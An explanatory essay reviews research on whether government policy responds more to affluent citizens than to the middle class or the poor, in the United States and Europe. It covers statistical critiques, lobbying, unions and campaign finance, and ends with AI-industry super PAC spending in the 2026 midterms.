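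Suppose that, among proposals the rich like more than the poor do, 38 percent pass when 20 percent of the poor support them and 48 percent pass when 40 percent do. Among proposals the poor like more, suppose 33 percent pass at 60 percent support among the poor and 43 percent pass at 80 percent. Within each set, the passage rate rises 10 points when support among the poor rises 20 points. But a single line fitted to all four results is flat, because the proposals with the most support among the poor are in the set that passes less often.

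When Enns added a variable for which group liked a proposal more, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the coefficient for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also found that Gilens's approach implies that federal policy ignored Democrats and independents for two decades. Other researchers had applied the approach to men and women and concluded that women's preferences had essentially no effect. Such results are hard to believe when women are a majority of the electorate.

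Enns states explicitly that the corrected estimates don't show that the poor have influence. He simulated three scenarios in which the true answer was known, removed data from each so that the paradox could not arise, and ran the regressions.

| Whose preferences drive policy in the simulation | Estimated coefficient for the poor | Estimated coefficient for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 0.30 | 0.34 |
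| Only the affluent | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The estimates are practically the same in all three worlds, so we can't use them to tell which one Americans live in. Enns also doubts the joint regression of Gilens and Page, because its result is sensitive to the size of the correction for shared survey error, which he thinks is almost certainly too large. Judging by the algebra above, though, a smaller correction would push the middle's estimated effect below zero. That would be a reason to distrust the regression, but it wouldn't suggest that the middle is powerful.

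In Enns's model with the added variable, the odds of adoption at a given level of support among the poor were about three times higher when the affluent liked the proposal more than the poor did. Enns doubts that this is always an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of them supported a $700 million cut in Medicare, compared with 6 percent of the poor, so a better chance of passing would have gone against what most affluent people wanted. He suggests that organized interests, the superrich or politicians' own views may explain why such proposals do better. If so, the median voter would be losing to someone other than the people at the 90th percentile.

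Enns finally treats the public as a single group. Public support then has a coefficient of 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups, but the difference is not statistically significant. This result undercuts any claim that public opinion is irrelevant. However, it is weak evidence on whether citizens have equal influence, because the public includes the affluent, and the coefficient would be positive even if politicians listened only to them.

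### Tests that don't use Gilens's data

Some researchers have compared how legislators vote with what their constituents want. Larry Bartels found that US senators around 1990 responded most to affluent constituents, less to those with middle incomes and not at all to the poor. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson could not reproduce this difference with two larger datasets. In California, Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of rich and poor neighborhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer residents were less well represented. Using residents' actual votes avoids survey error, but issues on the ballot are unusually visible.

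Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. Senators mostly follow the voters of their own party. Republican voters are richer on average, so Republican senators often vote with the rich and Democratic senators with the poor. On this account, whose preferences prevail depends on which party wins elections. A study published the next year found that senators of both parties respond more to the richer voters within their party, so partisanship probably doesn't explain all of the tilt toward the affluent.

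*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* compiles 1,163 estimates from 25 studies in the United States and other democracies. Overall, policy outcomes match the preferences of the rich more closely. The gap is much larger in regressions that include several income groups at once than in those that test each group separately. Division by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the groups' preferences, would produce this pattern. The larger gap may partly reflect a real difference in influence and partly enlarged measurement error, and the review does not establish how much is due to each.

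### What survey questions leave out

Gilens's data cover only issues that polling organizations asked about. National surveys rarely ask about matters as narrow as a tax break for two companies, and Gilens and Page suspect that interest groups are especially successful on such matters. The dataset also includes only proposed policy changes, so it misses the loss to the lowest-paid workers when Congress leaves the minimum wage alone while prices rise.

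The survey data include almost no information about the top 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Gilens and Page argue that their affluent group understates the effect of real wealth. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2 percent of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. Enns rejects the use of the affluent as a proxy for the wealthy. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the combined pay of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, and could not afford the donations that some networks of wealthy donors require. If billionaires drive policy, the affluent may look influential only because their views are somewhat closer to those of billionaires than the average person's are.

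The data only partly capture power over the agenda. They include many proposals that Congress never seriously considered, but they don't distinguish proposals that Congress refused to take up from those it voted down. Wealthy people and organizations can also influence what the public wants. If they succeed, they partly cause the agreement between their preferences and the public's that Enns describes as coincidence.

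Causation may also run from policy to opinion. People who follow politics closely may come to support a proposal because leaders they trust are already preparing to pass it. If the affluent do this more than others, their support would predict adoption without causing it. Measuring opinion before the policy changes doesn't rule this out, because politicians often announce their plans well in advance.

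### How strong the evidence is

One pattern can be seen from counts alone, so objections to the regressions do not affect it. The table uses the totals that Branham and colleagues published for all 1,779 proposals.

| Majorities of the middle and the rich | Adoption rate when the rich were more favorable | Adoption rate when the middle was more favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Both in favor | 44% of 463 | 35% of 515 |
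| Both opposed | 28% of 344 | 17% of 272 |
| On opposite sides | 37% of 107 | 26% of 78 |

Proposals that the rich liked more than the middle did passed 9 to 12 percentage points more often, whatever the majorities thought. Because some questions repeat, the evidence is weaker than 1,779 separate cases would provide, but the difference in the first two rows is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. American policy between 1981 and 2002 very likely leaned somewhat toward what the rich preferred.

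Part of this lean toward the affluent probably reflects political influence, though this is less certain. That influence may belong to the affluent themselves or to richer people and businesses with similar views. The evidence does not establish that average citizens have no influence at all. That claim depends on a correction that could easily be wrong, and the tests that don't need the correction show a modest disadvantage. The evidence also does not establish that the middle and the affluent are equally influential.

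The dates also limit what these findings can show about how a falling labor share affects political responsiveness. The surveys Gilens used end in 2002, and nearly all of the fall in the US labor share, as measured by the nonfarm business series, came after 2000. Any tilt toward the affluent that he measured therefore existed before most of the decline.

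## Whose preferences predict policy in other democracies

American political scientists often explain policy's tilt toward the affluent by American conditions, above all expensive campaigns that depend on private donors. Northern Europe is a test of this explanation because parties there rely largely on public money and membership dues, unions are stronger, and taxes and benefits redistribute more income than in the United States. If Gutiérrez and Piton are right that the labor share has barely fallen in northern Europe, its decline would not explain a tilt toward the affluent there either.

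### Gilens's method in four countries

Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2018), in *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich*, found the American pattern in Germany too. They matched 842 proposals from German surveys between 1980 and 2013 with what the government did. Decisions tracked the opinions of the rich but were unrelated, or even negatively related, to those of the poor. Only one of their two surveys recorded income, and only from 1998, so they also grouped people by occupation. The result is surprising given how Germany funds its campaigns. The state has subsidized them since 1959, and parties must publish every donation above 10,000 euros. The six main parties together spent about $200 million on the 2013 election, while Hillary Clinton alone spent $1.2 billion on her 2016 presidential campaign.

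In *Unequal policy responsiveness in the Netherlands* (2019), Wouter Schakel studied 291 policy proposals and found that Dutch policy responds much more strongly to the preferences of people with high incomes than to those of people with low or median incomes. He tested several possible reasons, including unequal political participation and the social backgrounds of legislators. He found some evidence that unequal participation contributes, though a later review calls his evidence inconclusive. Ruben Mathisen built a similar dataset for Norway and Mikael Persson built one for Sweden.

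The researchers later pooled these four datasets, using the same income percentiles as Gilens but allowing only two years for a proposal to become policy. The last column shows how much more likely a proposal was to pass when support was 10 points higher among the affluent than in the middle, with the middle's support held constant.

| Country | Years | Proposals | Adopted within two years | Extra chance of adoption |
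|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1998–2016 | 266 | 57% | 15 points |
| Netherlands | 1979–2012 | 291 | 20% | 11 points |
| Norway | 1966–2014 | 557 | 21% | 7 points |
| Sweden | 1960–2012 | 844 | 13% | 4 points |

The countries' figures aren't directly comparable. The German questions come from commercial pollsters, who tend to ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, while academics designed the Swedish ones.

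The estimated size of the affluent advantage is also doubtful. When the researchers tested each group alone, the middle's support predicted adoption about half as strongly as the affluent's, and the poor's about a quarter as strongly. The middle's ratio is suspiciously low, because the spread of support in the data implies a correlation of roughly 0.85 to 0.9 between the middle's support and the affluent's. Even if politicians listened only to the affluent, the middle's support should then predict adoption about four fifths as strongly. A ratio of one half implies that politicians did the opposite of what the middle wanted. A regression that includes both groups does produce a significantly negative coefficient for the middle, which the researchers attribute to survey error that the groups share.

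They tried to avoid the problem by predicting adoption from the gap between the two groups and the middle's own support. For the affluent and the middle, though, this is the same regression rearranged:

g × (affluent − middle) + m × middle = g × affluent + (m − g) × middle

In the pooled data g is 0.91 and m is about 0.3, so the middle's own effect is still about −0.6. The affluent probably have an advantage in these countries, but something besides influence seems to be inflating the estimates. When the researchers kept only proposals on which the groups differed by at least 10 points, they found no response to the middle or the poor. Enns's objection about Simpson's paradox applies to that test as much as to Gilens's original test.

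Persson suggests that affluent Swedes may look influential partly because they are more content with things as they are. On average, 55 percent of the poor and 48 percent of the affluent supported a proposed change, and governments adopted few of the proposals. He found that all income groups liked the adopted changes about equally, but the poor were much keener on those that were not adopted. In the other three countries, the groups supported change at almost the same rate, so this can't be the general explanation.

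In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden taken together, the estimated advantage of the affluent over the middle was about 60 percent smaller when left-wing parties held every ministry than when they held none. In Norway, the affluent had an advantage only when the left was in power, but this pattern disappeared on economic and welfare issues.

### A small gap in thirty countries

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) covers far more countries with a simpler measure. Persson and Sundell took about 3,000 proposals from international surveys in 30 European countries between 1978 and 2017 and checked whether each had become policy five years later. For each income group, they recorded the proportion that supported the proposal if it had become policy, or the proportion that opposed it if it hadn't. The average of these proportions measures policy congruence without a regression.

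The income groups are the bottom 20 percent, the middle 60 percent and the top 20 percent. The last row of the table is a benchmark showing the congruence each group would have had if governments had adopted a random fifth of the proposals.

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for change | 51.3% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Congruence | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
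| Congruence with a random fifth adopted | 49.2% | 50.1% | 51.2% |

Richer people get the policy outcome they want more often, by 3.4 points. They would lead by 2 points even if nobody had any influence, because they want less change and most proposals fail. That leaves about 1.4 points unexplained, but that figure depends on the share of proposals that governments adopted. If governments adopted half, richer people's preference for less change would explain none of the 3.4-point gap.

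Persson and Sundell stress that the gap is consistent. High-income citizens had higher congruence than low-income citizens in 92 percent of the years, and the gap was between 2 and 5 percentage points in most countries. Congruence varies more between countries than between rich and poor within a country. For example, average congruence for low-income citizens was about 58 percent in Denmark and Portugal but just over 50 percent in Switzerland.

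A footnote reports a different measure, how often policy matched what a majority of each group wanted. It did so 51 percent of the time for the middle, 48 percent for the rich, and 40 percent for the poor. Persson and Sundell distrust this measure because small changes in question wording can turn a minority into a majority. Their caution is fair, but the two measures agree only that the poor do worst.

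They also tested whether the gap between rich and poor varies with income inequality, campaign finance rules, voter turnout or the share of employees who belong to a union. None of the four had a statistically significant effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regressions remove all fixed differences between countries. They can show whether the Swedish gap grew when Swedish unions shrank, but not whether Sweden has a smaller gap than Poland because its unions are larger.

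The estimates are also imprecise. Union density probably runs from 0 to 1 in the data, given the size of its coefficient (−1.07). If so, a 20-point drop in membership would widen the gap by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The data therefore can't rule out that such a drop would widen the 3.4-point gap by half.

### Information instead of influence

Mads Elkjær (2020) studied 18 areas of public spending in Denmark from 1985 to 2017. Changes in spending followed the wishes of affluent Danes more closely than those of other Danes, much as in the United States. According to *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review by Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard, he attributed this to affluent Danes being better informed. They tended to want what standard macroeconomic policy recommends, so the government's decisions matched their wishes whether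 or not it was responding to them.

Elkjær and Torben Iversen made the general argument in a paper on 21 rich democracies. Governments usually let spending rise in a recession, and well-informed people tend to approve. People who think of the state as a household want it to cut spending instead. In the hypothetical figures below, which are percentages of GDP, the middle class decides the long-run level of spending.

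| | Recession | Boom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| What the middle wants | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20 |
| What the affluent want | 19 | 17 | 18 |

If spending rises when the affluent want more and the middle class wants less, a researcher who studies only changes would conclude that the government follows the affluent and goes against the middle class, even if average spending is exactly what the middle class wants. Elkjær and Iversen found in actual data that changes in spending followed the preferences of the affluent, while long-run levels followed those of the middle class.

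Käppner, Joosten and colleagues (2021), in *Voter Preferences and Redistributive Policy*, a working paper from the University of Geneva, disagree for several reasons. Voters and politicians argue about small departures from existing policy, so changes are arguably the right thing to study. Repeatedly electing politicians who share the views of the affluent would itself be a way of representing the affluent. The argument concerns spending, while studies in Gilens's style also cover proposals such as same-sex marriage, which have little to do with managing a recession.

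The information argument may still apply to such proposals through the reverse causation described earlier, in which well-informed people adjust their views to what politicians are likely to do. The pooled study of four countries offers some evidence against this. On economic and welfare issues before 1998, left-wing governments responded as much to low- and middle-income citizens as to the affluent, while right-wing governments responded mainly to the affluent. If the pattern came only from affluent people adjusting their views, it's unclear why they would adjust to the plans of right-wing governments but not left-wing ones. But this is one subset of the data, and information could still account for part of the gap elsewhere.

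### How far the method decides the answer

Käppner and colleagues tried to settle a disagreement among studies over whether the rich or the middle class dominate. They combined survey data from more than 50 countries over four decades into a single scale of support for redistribution among the bottom, middle and top thirds of earners. They then compared this support with the generosity of welfare benefits, social spending and how much taxes and transfers reduce inequality. Their regressions cover up to about 390 country-years in 40 countries.

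Using the methods of earlier papers, they reproduced both results. Leaving out the middle-income group made the rich look dominant on welfare benefits, and comparing levels of spending between countries made the middle look dominant. Neither result survived reasonable changes, such as including all three groups or using a different measure of redistribution. They found no consistent advantage for the affluent over the middle, and hardly any policy response to public opinion. The poor did worst, as they found no significant positive response to this group's preferences in any model.

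The weak results probably reflect the limits of the data more than how democracies work. Across countries, the preferences of the middle third have a correlation above 0.97 with those of each of the other thirds, so their effects are hard to separate. When the middle's preferences are the only predictor of welfare benefits, their estimated effect is 0.43, with a standard error of 0.12. With all three groups included, the estimate is 0.58, but the standard error rises to 0.49, so the middle could have no influence or a great deal of it.

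Elkjær and Klitgaard's review shows how common such ambiguity is. They sorted the published comparisons between income groups by whose preferences policy responded to more.

| Result | Rich compared with poor | Rich compared with middle |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to the rich | about 65% | about 60% |
| About equal | 5% | 15% |
| Stronger response to the other group | 12% | about 10% |
| Unclear | 18% | 14% |

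The review also estimates how much joint regressions, which include several income groups at once, widen the gap. After adjusting for other differences between studies, the probability of the most extreme finding, that policy follows the rich and moves against the poor, is 8 percent when each group has its own regression and 59 percent when the groups share one. For the rich and the middle, the probabilities are 9 and 15 percent. Studies that use only proposals on which the groups disagree also find larger gaps. How far apart the income groups are, such as whether "rich" means the top fifth or the top tenth, makes little difference.

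Elkjær and Klitgaard use these patterns to ask whether the joint regressions measure real influence. If the regressions do, the choice of method should matter less in Europe, where the two researchers think poorer citizens have more power. It matters just as much there as in the United States, which suggests that the regressions have a statistical problem. This reasoning assumes that poorer Europeans have more influence, which is what the studies disagree about. But the conclusion fits the algebra above, where the four-country regression gave the middle an implausible negative effect.

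The review also found that studies of other democracies report the extreme result about 7 times in 10, compared with 3 in 10 for American studies. Elkjær and Klitgaard think this is partly because the comparative studies rely more on joint regressions. So the evidence gives little reason to think that European democracies are much more equal than the American one, though it doesn't show that they are less equal.

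### Unequal response without a falling labor share

The safest conclusion is that policy in northern Europe leans toward the affluent and away from the poor, by an amount that researchers can't measure well. It is less certain that people in the middle are also at a disadvantage. Even this modest conclusion is a problem for the argument that a falling labor share explains unequal responsiveness. Norway and Sweden have some of the strongest unions in the world, which negotiate over policy with governments and employers, and German parties don't depend on large donors. If responsiveness is unequal there too, then it can be unequal without a low labor share or the weak unions that may have caused that low share.

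If the income of capital owners bought influence, or if governments feared losing their investment, the affluent's advantage should be largest on taxes, regulation and welfare. But in the four-country data, their estimated advantage over the middle is 0.79 on economic and welfare issues and 0.91 on all issues. In Norway, they had no statistically significant advantage on economic issues. These regressions share the flaws described above, but there's no obvious reason why those flaws would hide a larger effect on economic issues.

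These findings don't rule out that a lower labor share would make responsiveness more unequal. For instance, legislators everywhere tend to be university-educated professionals with above-average incomes. This could produce some unequal responsiveness in any democracy, and a lower labor share could add to it. None of these studies tested the labor share directly.

A defender of the argument could also reply that these countries have themselves become more unequal. German, Dutch and Swedish governments made taxes and spending less redistributive in the 1990s and 2000s. The pooled study found a matching change in responsiveness. Left-wing governments no longer stood out on economic and welfare issues from 1998 onward, and the affluent's advantage under right-wing governments appeared to grow. *Ideological congruence and socio-economic inequality*, which compares Dutch voters with their members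 of parliament, also reports that the members' views are much closer to those of richer and more educated citizens, and that the gap has widened.

This reply has some merit, but the evidence for it is thin. The German data start in 1998, so only the later period includes Germany, the country with the largest estimated tilt. Some of the apparent change may come from adding it. Changes in the parties could also explain the result. Social Democrats moved toward the center in the 1990s, and in Germany their government with the Greens cut welfare benefits that poorer voters strongly wanted to keep. Finally, income inequality isn't the same as the labor share. If Gutiérrez and Piton are right, inequality rose in these countries mostly without a shift of income from workers to owners.

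Persson and Sundell's test of inequality doesn't support the reply either. Within countries, the gap in congruence was slightly smaller when incomes were more unequal, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

Unequal responsiveness might also have caused some of the rise in inequality, instead of resulting from it. *Representational Inequality and Welfare State Change*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, argues that unequal representation by social class helps explain how governments have restructured their welfare states. If so, a rise in both inequality and unequal responsiveness in the same country is weak evidence that people lose influence when they lose income.

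## How money and organization shape policy

Policy seems to favor the affluent even in countries where the state provides most of the parties' funding, so private campaign money can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have studied other possible explanations: lobbying, legislators' backgrounds, governments' need for private investment, and the decline of unions. Their studies measure different outcomes, and people often confuse three of them.

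If the owners of a bank meet a senator about a rule they dislike, they have access. If the rule changes because of the meeting, they have influence. They have prevailed over the majority only if most citizens wanted to keep the old rule. A visitors' log can prove that the meeting happened, but proving influence requires knowing what the senator would have done without it, and showing that the majority lost also requires opinion data. Gilens compared policy with opinion but couldn't show how anyone brought about a result. The studies below show more about how influence works and less about who wins.

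### Access

Interest groups tend to give money to legislators who already agree with them, and legislators like to meet people they agree with. Donors would therefore get more meetings than other people even if legislators ignored money. But if groups give mainly to legislators whose support is in doubt, donations could influence votes and still show no correlation with them. A 2003 survey of research on campaign money found that more than three quarters of it was inconclusive or reached opposite conclusions.

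*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) avoided this problem by using an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal organization with about 3.5 million members, asked 191 congressional offices to meet a dozen or so local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns. The researchers put similar offices in groups of three and picked one from each group at random. The email to that office called the visitors "local campaign donors", and the emails to the other two called them "local constituents".

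| Most senior person who met the visitors | Office told "constituents" (127) | Office told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Other staff | 37.8% | 29.7% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Attendees labeled as donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 8 of 64 offices, compared with 3 of 127 for those labeled as constituents. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The label made much less difference to whether an office granted a meeting at all.

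The email didn't claim that the visitors had donated to the legislator, so some offices may have been hoping for a first donation, or trying to keep one from going to an opponent. A study that only compares legislators who received a donor's money with those who didn't would miss this, because a gift to one legislator can also help the donor get access to others. The donor label in the email is also far weaker than a large check handed over in person.

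The experiment covers one party, one organization and one bill. Some offices may have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The effect on policy is unknown, since Congress never voted on the bill and only nine legislators cosponsored it during the study, in the same proportion in both groups. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a field experiment with freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This is weak evidence against the result for Congress, because the law obliges officials to answer records requests, while members of Congress choose whom to see. It suggests, though, that the result may not extend to routine dealings with government.

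### Lobbying and market power

Businesses accounted for 87 percent of US lobbying spending in 2019, according to data cited by Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*. They ask whether firms lobby more when they face less competition. In their model, the price of a product is

price = A + R − Q

where A is the size of the market, Q is the amount the firms produce and R is how far regulation favors them, for instance through a tariff on foreign rivals. Each unit costs 1 to make. If A is 11, two competing firms together earn 22.2 without any favors and 26.9 when R is 1, a gain of 4.7. If the two merge, the single firm earns 25 without favors and 30.25 with them, a gain of 5.25. Competition wears away part of what regulation is worth to the firms, so in this example a merger makes the same favor about an eighth more valuable.

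The data fit this prediction. Cowgill and his coauthors followed companies registered with the US securities regulator from 1999 to 2017. They treated merging firms as one unit both before and after the merger, so that combining two lobbying budgets wouldn't look like an increase. After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms usually spent. Mergers also made firms 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, at a time when few firms lobbied at all. Once a firm had such a team, it lobbied in an average of 87 percent of the remaining half-years. Donations also rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but that result is not statistically significant in every test.

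Firms decide when to merge, so some other factor could cause both the merger and the lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues address this with a second method, based on economy-wide waves of mergers that affected some companies more than others. They also found little sign that firms had increased their lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved. Other researchers, comparing whole industries, did not find a strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying, so the link may appear only when looking at individual firms.

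This is the best evidence that market power, one proposed cause of the falling labor share, has political consequences. If large firms with high markups caused part of the fall, the same change probably gave them more reason to lobby. But the study measures only what firms spend, not what they won. Earlier research suggests that politically connected firms get more government assistance and avoid enforcement more often, although connected firms may differ from others in many ways. None of these tests includes public opinion, and some of the favors firms lobby for, such as tariffs, can be popular.

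### Who holds office

Legislators can support a policy without being lobbied if they already agree with it. The political scientist Nicholas Carnes argued in *White-Collar Government* (2013) that policy favors the better-off partly because so few legislators have ever done working-class jobs. Workers in manual, service and clerical jobs make up more than half of the US labor force, but people who came to politics from such jobs have never held more than about 2 percent of the seats in Congress. Across the OECD countries, working-class people make up 58 percent of the population but 5 percent of national legislators, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute.

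Legislators from working-class backgrounds tend to hold more left-wing economic views, keep in closer contact with unions and vote more often for redistribution than other legislators, even those in their own party. These differences could have large effects on policy. Suppose 60 percent of working-class legislators and 40 percent of the rest would vote for higher unemployment benefits. The bill would fail with 41 percent of the vote if working-class legislators held 5 percent of seats, but pass with about 52 percent if they held 58 percent.

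This calculation assumes that legislators vote as their former jobs incline them to, regardless of party pressure. It also assumes that class causes the gap in voting, which is uncertain because researchers can't randomly assign careers to legislators. Districts that elect former bricklayers may be further to the left to begin with.

Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu ran experiments in Britain, the United States and Argentina to study why there are so few working-class politicians. They showed people pairs of invented candidates with randomly varied backgrounds. Voters were about as willing to support a worker as a professional, so the shortage seems to begin before election day. In a later book, *The Cash Ceiling*, Carnes blames the practical burden of running, since few people paid by the hour can take months off to campaign, and party recruiters, who tend to look among people like themselves.

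These barriers don't depend on large donors, so they could help explain the tilt toward the affluent in northern Europe.

### Business confidence

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom described how firms can influence policy without threatening anyone. Elected governments need jobs and growth to survive, but in a market economy private owners decide whether to invest. Officials can block a factory but can't order a firm to build one, so they have to make investment attractive. If a new tax makes projects look less profitable, each firm invests a little less, unemployment rises, and voters punish the government. Officials who foresee this may never propose the tax.

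The theory of structural power is hard to test because it predicts that some bills will never be drafted, and those bills leave no lobbying record, no donations and usually no survey question. Chatham House notes that researchers struggle to measure this power. It cites a study of Germany that found redistributive measures were somewhat less likely when public finances were under pressure. The effect was limited, and pressure on public finances is not the same as investor anxiety.

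In their 2019 book *Democracy and Prosperity*, Torben Iversen and David Soskice dispute the view that capital moves easily between countries. They argue that the most advanced firms depend on clusters of skilled people who live near and know each other and can't be moved as a group. A firm that left such a cluster would lose the knowledge that makes it profitable, so the government there can tax and regulate it. Skilled voters support parties that keep the advanced industries healthy. In this account, business and the middle class want many of the same policies, and democracy is stronger than Lindblom feared.

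There is some evidence for each side. Most rich countries have cut their corporate tax rates since the 1980s, as one would expect if governments compete for mobile investment. But Denmark still redistributes far more than the United States and hasn't lost its advanced firms, which is easier to explain if those firms have reasons to stay. Iversen and Soskice's reply depends on firms needing skilled workers in particular places, so it applies much less to industries that don't.

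Policies that benefit investors can also have majority support. Most Europeans live in owner-occupied homes, so much of the electorate gains when governments and central banks support asset prices. Chatham House describes a broad coalition for such policies that includes ordinary homeowners and elected politicians. Renters lose out and the richest owners gain most, but where homeownership is this common, the wealthy can get these policies without overriding the majority.

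### Unions as a counterweight

Unions can offset several of these advantages because they pool small sums into campaign money, employ lobbyists and give workers a route into politics. In *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2021), Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller combined the views of 223,000 survey respondents with the votes of their US House representatives and administrative records of union membership in each district. Representatives were about six to eight percentage points more responsive to poor constituents where union membership was one standard deviation higher. In districts with relatively strong unions, they responded about equally to rich and poor.

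Strong unions may reflect other conditions, such as an industrial past that also left behind a loyal Democratic electorate. Becher and Stegmueller control for the local economy and then use only the part of union membership that can be predicted from history and geography. This solves the problem if the old conditions affect today's votes only through unions, which is a strong assumption. The study also measures how representatives vote, which doesn't show whether policy changed for the poor, since some bills fail.

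Right-to-work laws let employees benefit from a union contract without paying the union, which shrinks its budget. In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, only one of which was covered by such a law. The laws reduced turnout by 2 to 3 percentage points and the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 points, enough to turn a win with 52 percent of the two-party vote into a loss.

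They also traced some of the steps in between. After the laws passed, unions gave less money to Democrats, campaigns contacted fewer potential Democratic voters, fewer working-class people served in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative.

Comparing neighbors across a state border removes many differences between states, but it can't separate the effect of union laws from that of other laws that change at the same border. A new state government that weakens unions may also change voting rules or draw new districts. One party's vote share is also only a rough measure of workers' influence, since Democratic politicians can ignore workers too. Persson and Sundell's European data show no significant effect of union membership, but the data are too imprecise to show whether one exists.

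If the estimates are roughly right, though, they support the idea that workers can lose influence even when the economy needs them as much as before, because a right-to-work law doesn't change how goods are produced.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, two opposing networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports state laws such as those of New York and California. Both companies stress that they are independent of the networks, but Anthropic has given money directly to one and OpenAI's president has given money to the other.

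| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override stricter state laws | Stricter regulation of AI |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

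The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated report published days after the vote. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which counts only independent expenditures on particular races, gives a lower total of $37.3 million for that network. Both networks drew on very few sources. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The committee still had $51.1 million in hand on that date, according to its report to the FEC (2026), the federal election regulator. By September, Public First's main group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into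 2026 election* (2026).

**Winning seats.** Leading the Future's 41 victories are weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates held safe seats. A donor who backed 48 candidates, each with an 85 percent chance of winning, would expect about 41 to win even if the money affected no races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed federal election records shortly before the vote. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes that analysis, reports that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

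The contested races went badly for the industry's side. Leading the Future and a sister committee spent between $4.1 million and $5.2 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

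Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. It spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, so the side with more money lost there too. Public First could claim the victories of Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who led the push for state AI laws in Colorado and California and will now sit in the House. The results might have been the same without either group's spending.

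The advertisements make it even harder to interpret a victory as support for the donors' policy, because they usually didn't mention AI, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network supported both candidates.

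Spending on safe candidates makes more sense as a way to keep access to friendly members of Congress than as a way to change election results. The AI super PAC network Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, a California Republican it counted among its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Obernolte agreed with much of the network's agenda before it spent anything on him, so it is hard to tell whether the money influenced him. Kalla and Broockman set out to solve this problem. Spending doesn't always win agreement, either. The network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

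The industry's main goal was a federal law to override state AI rules, and it doesn't have one. In July 2025, before the network had collected its first donations, the Senate rejected a broad proposal of this kind 99 to 1. The White House then tried to act without Congress. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. A White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement followed, but none of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

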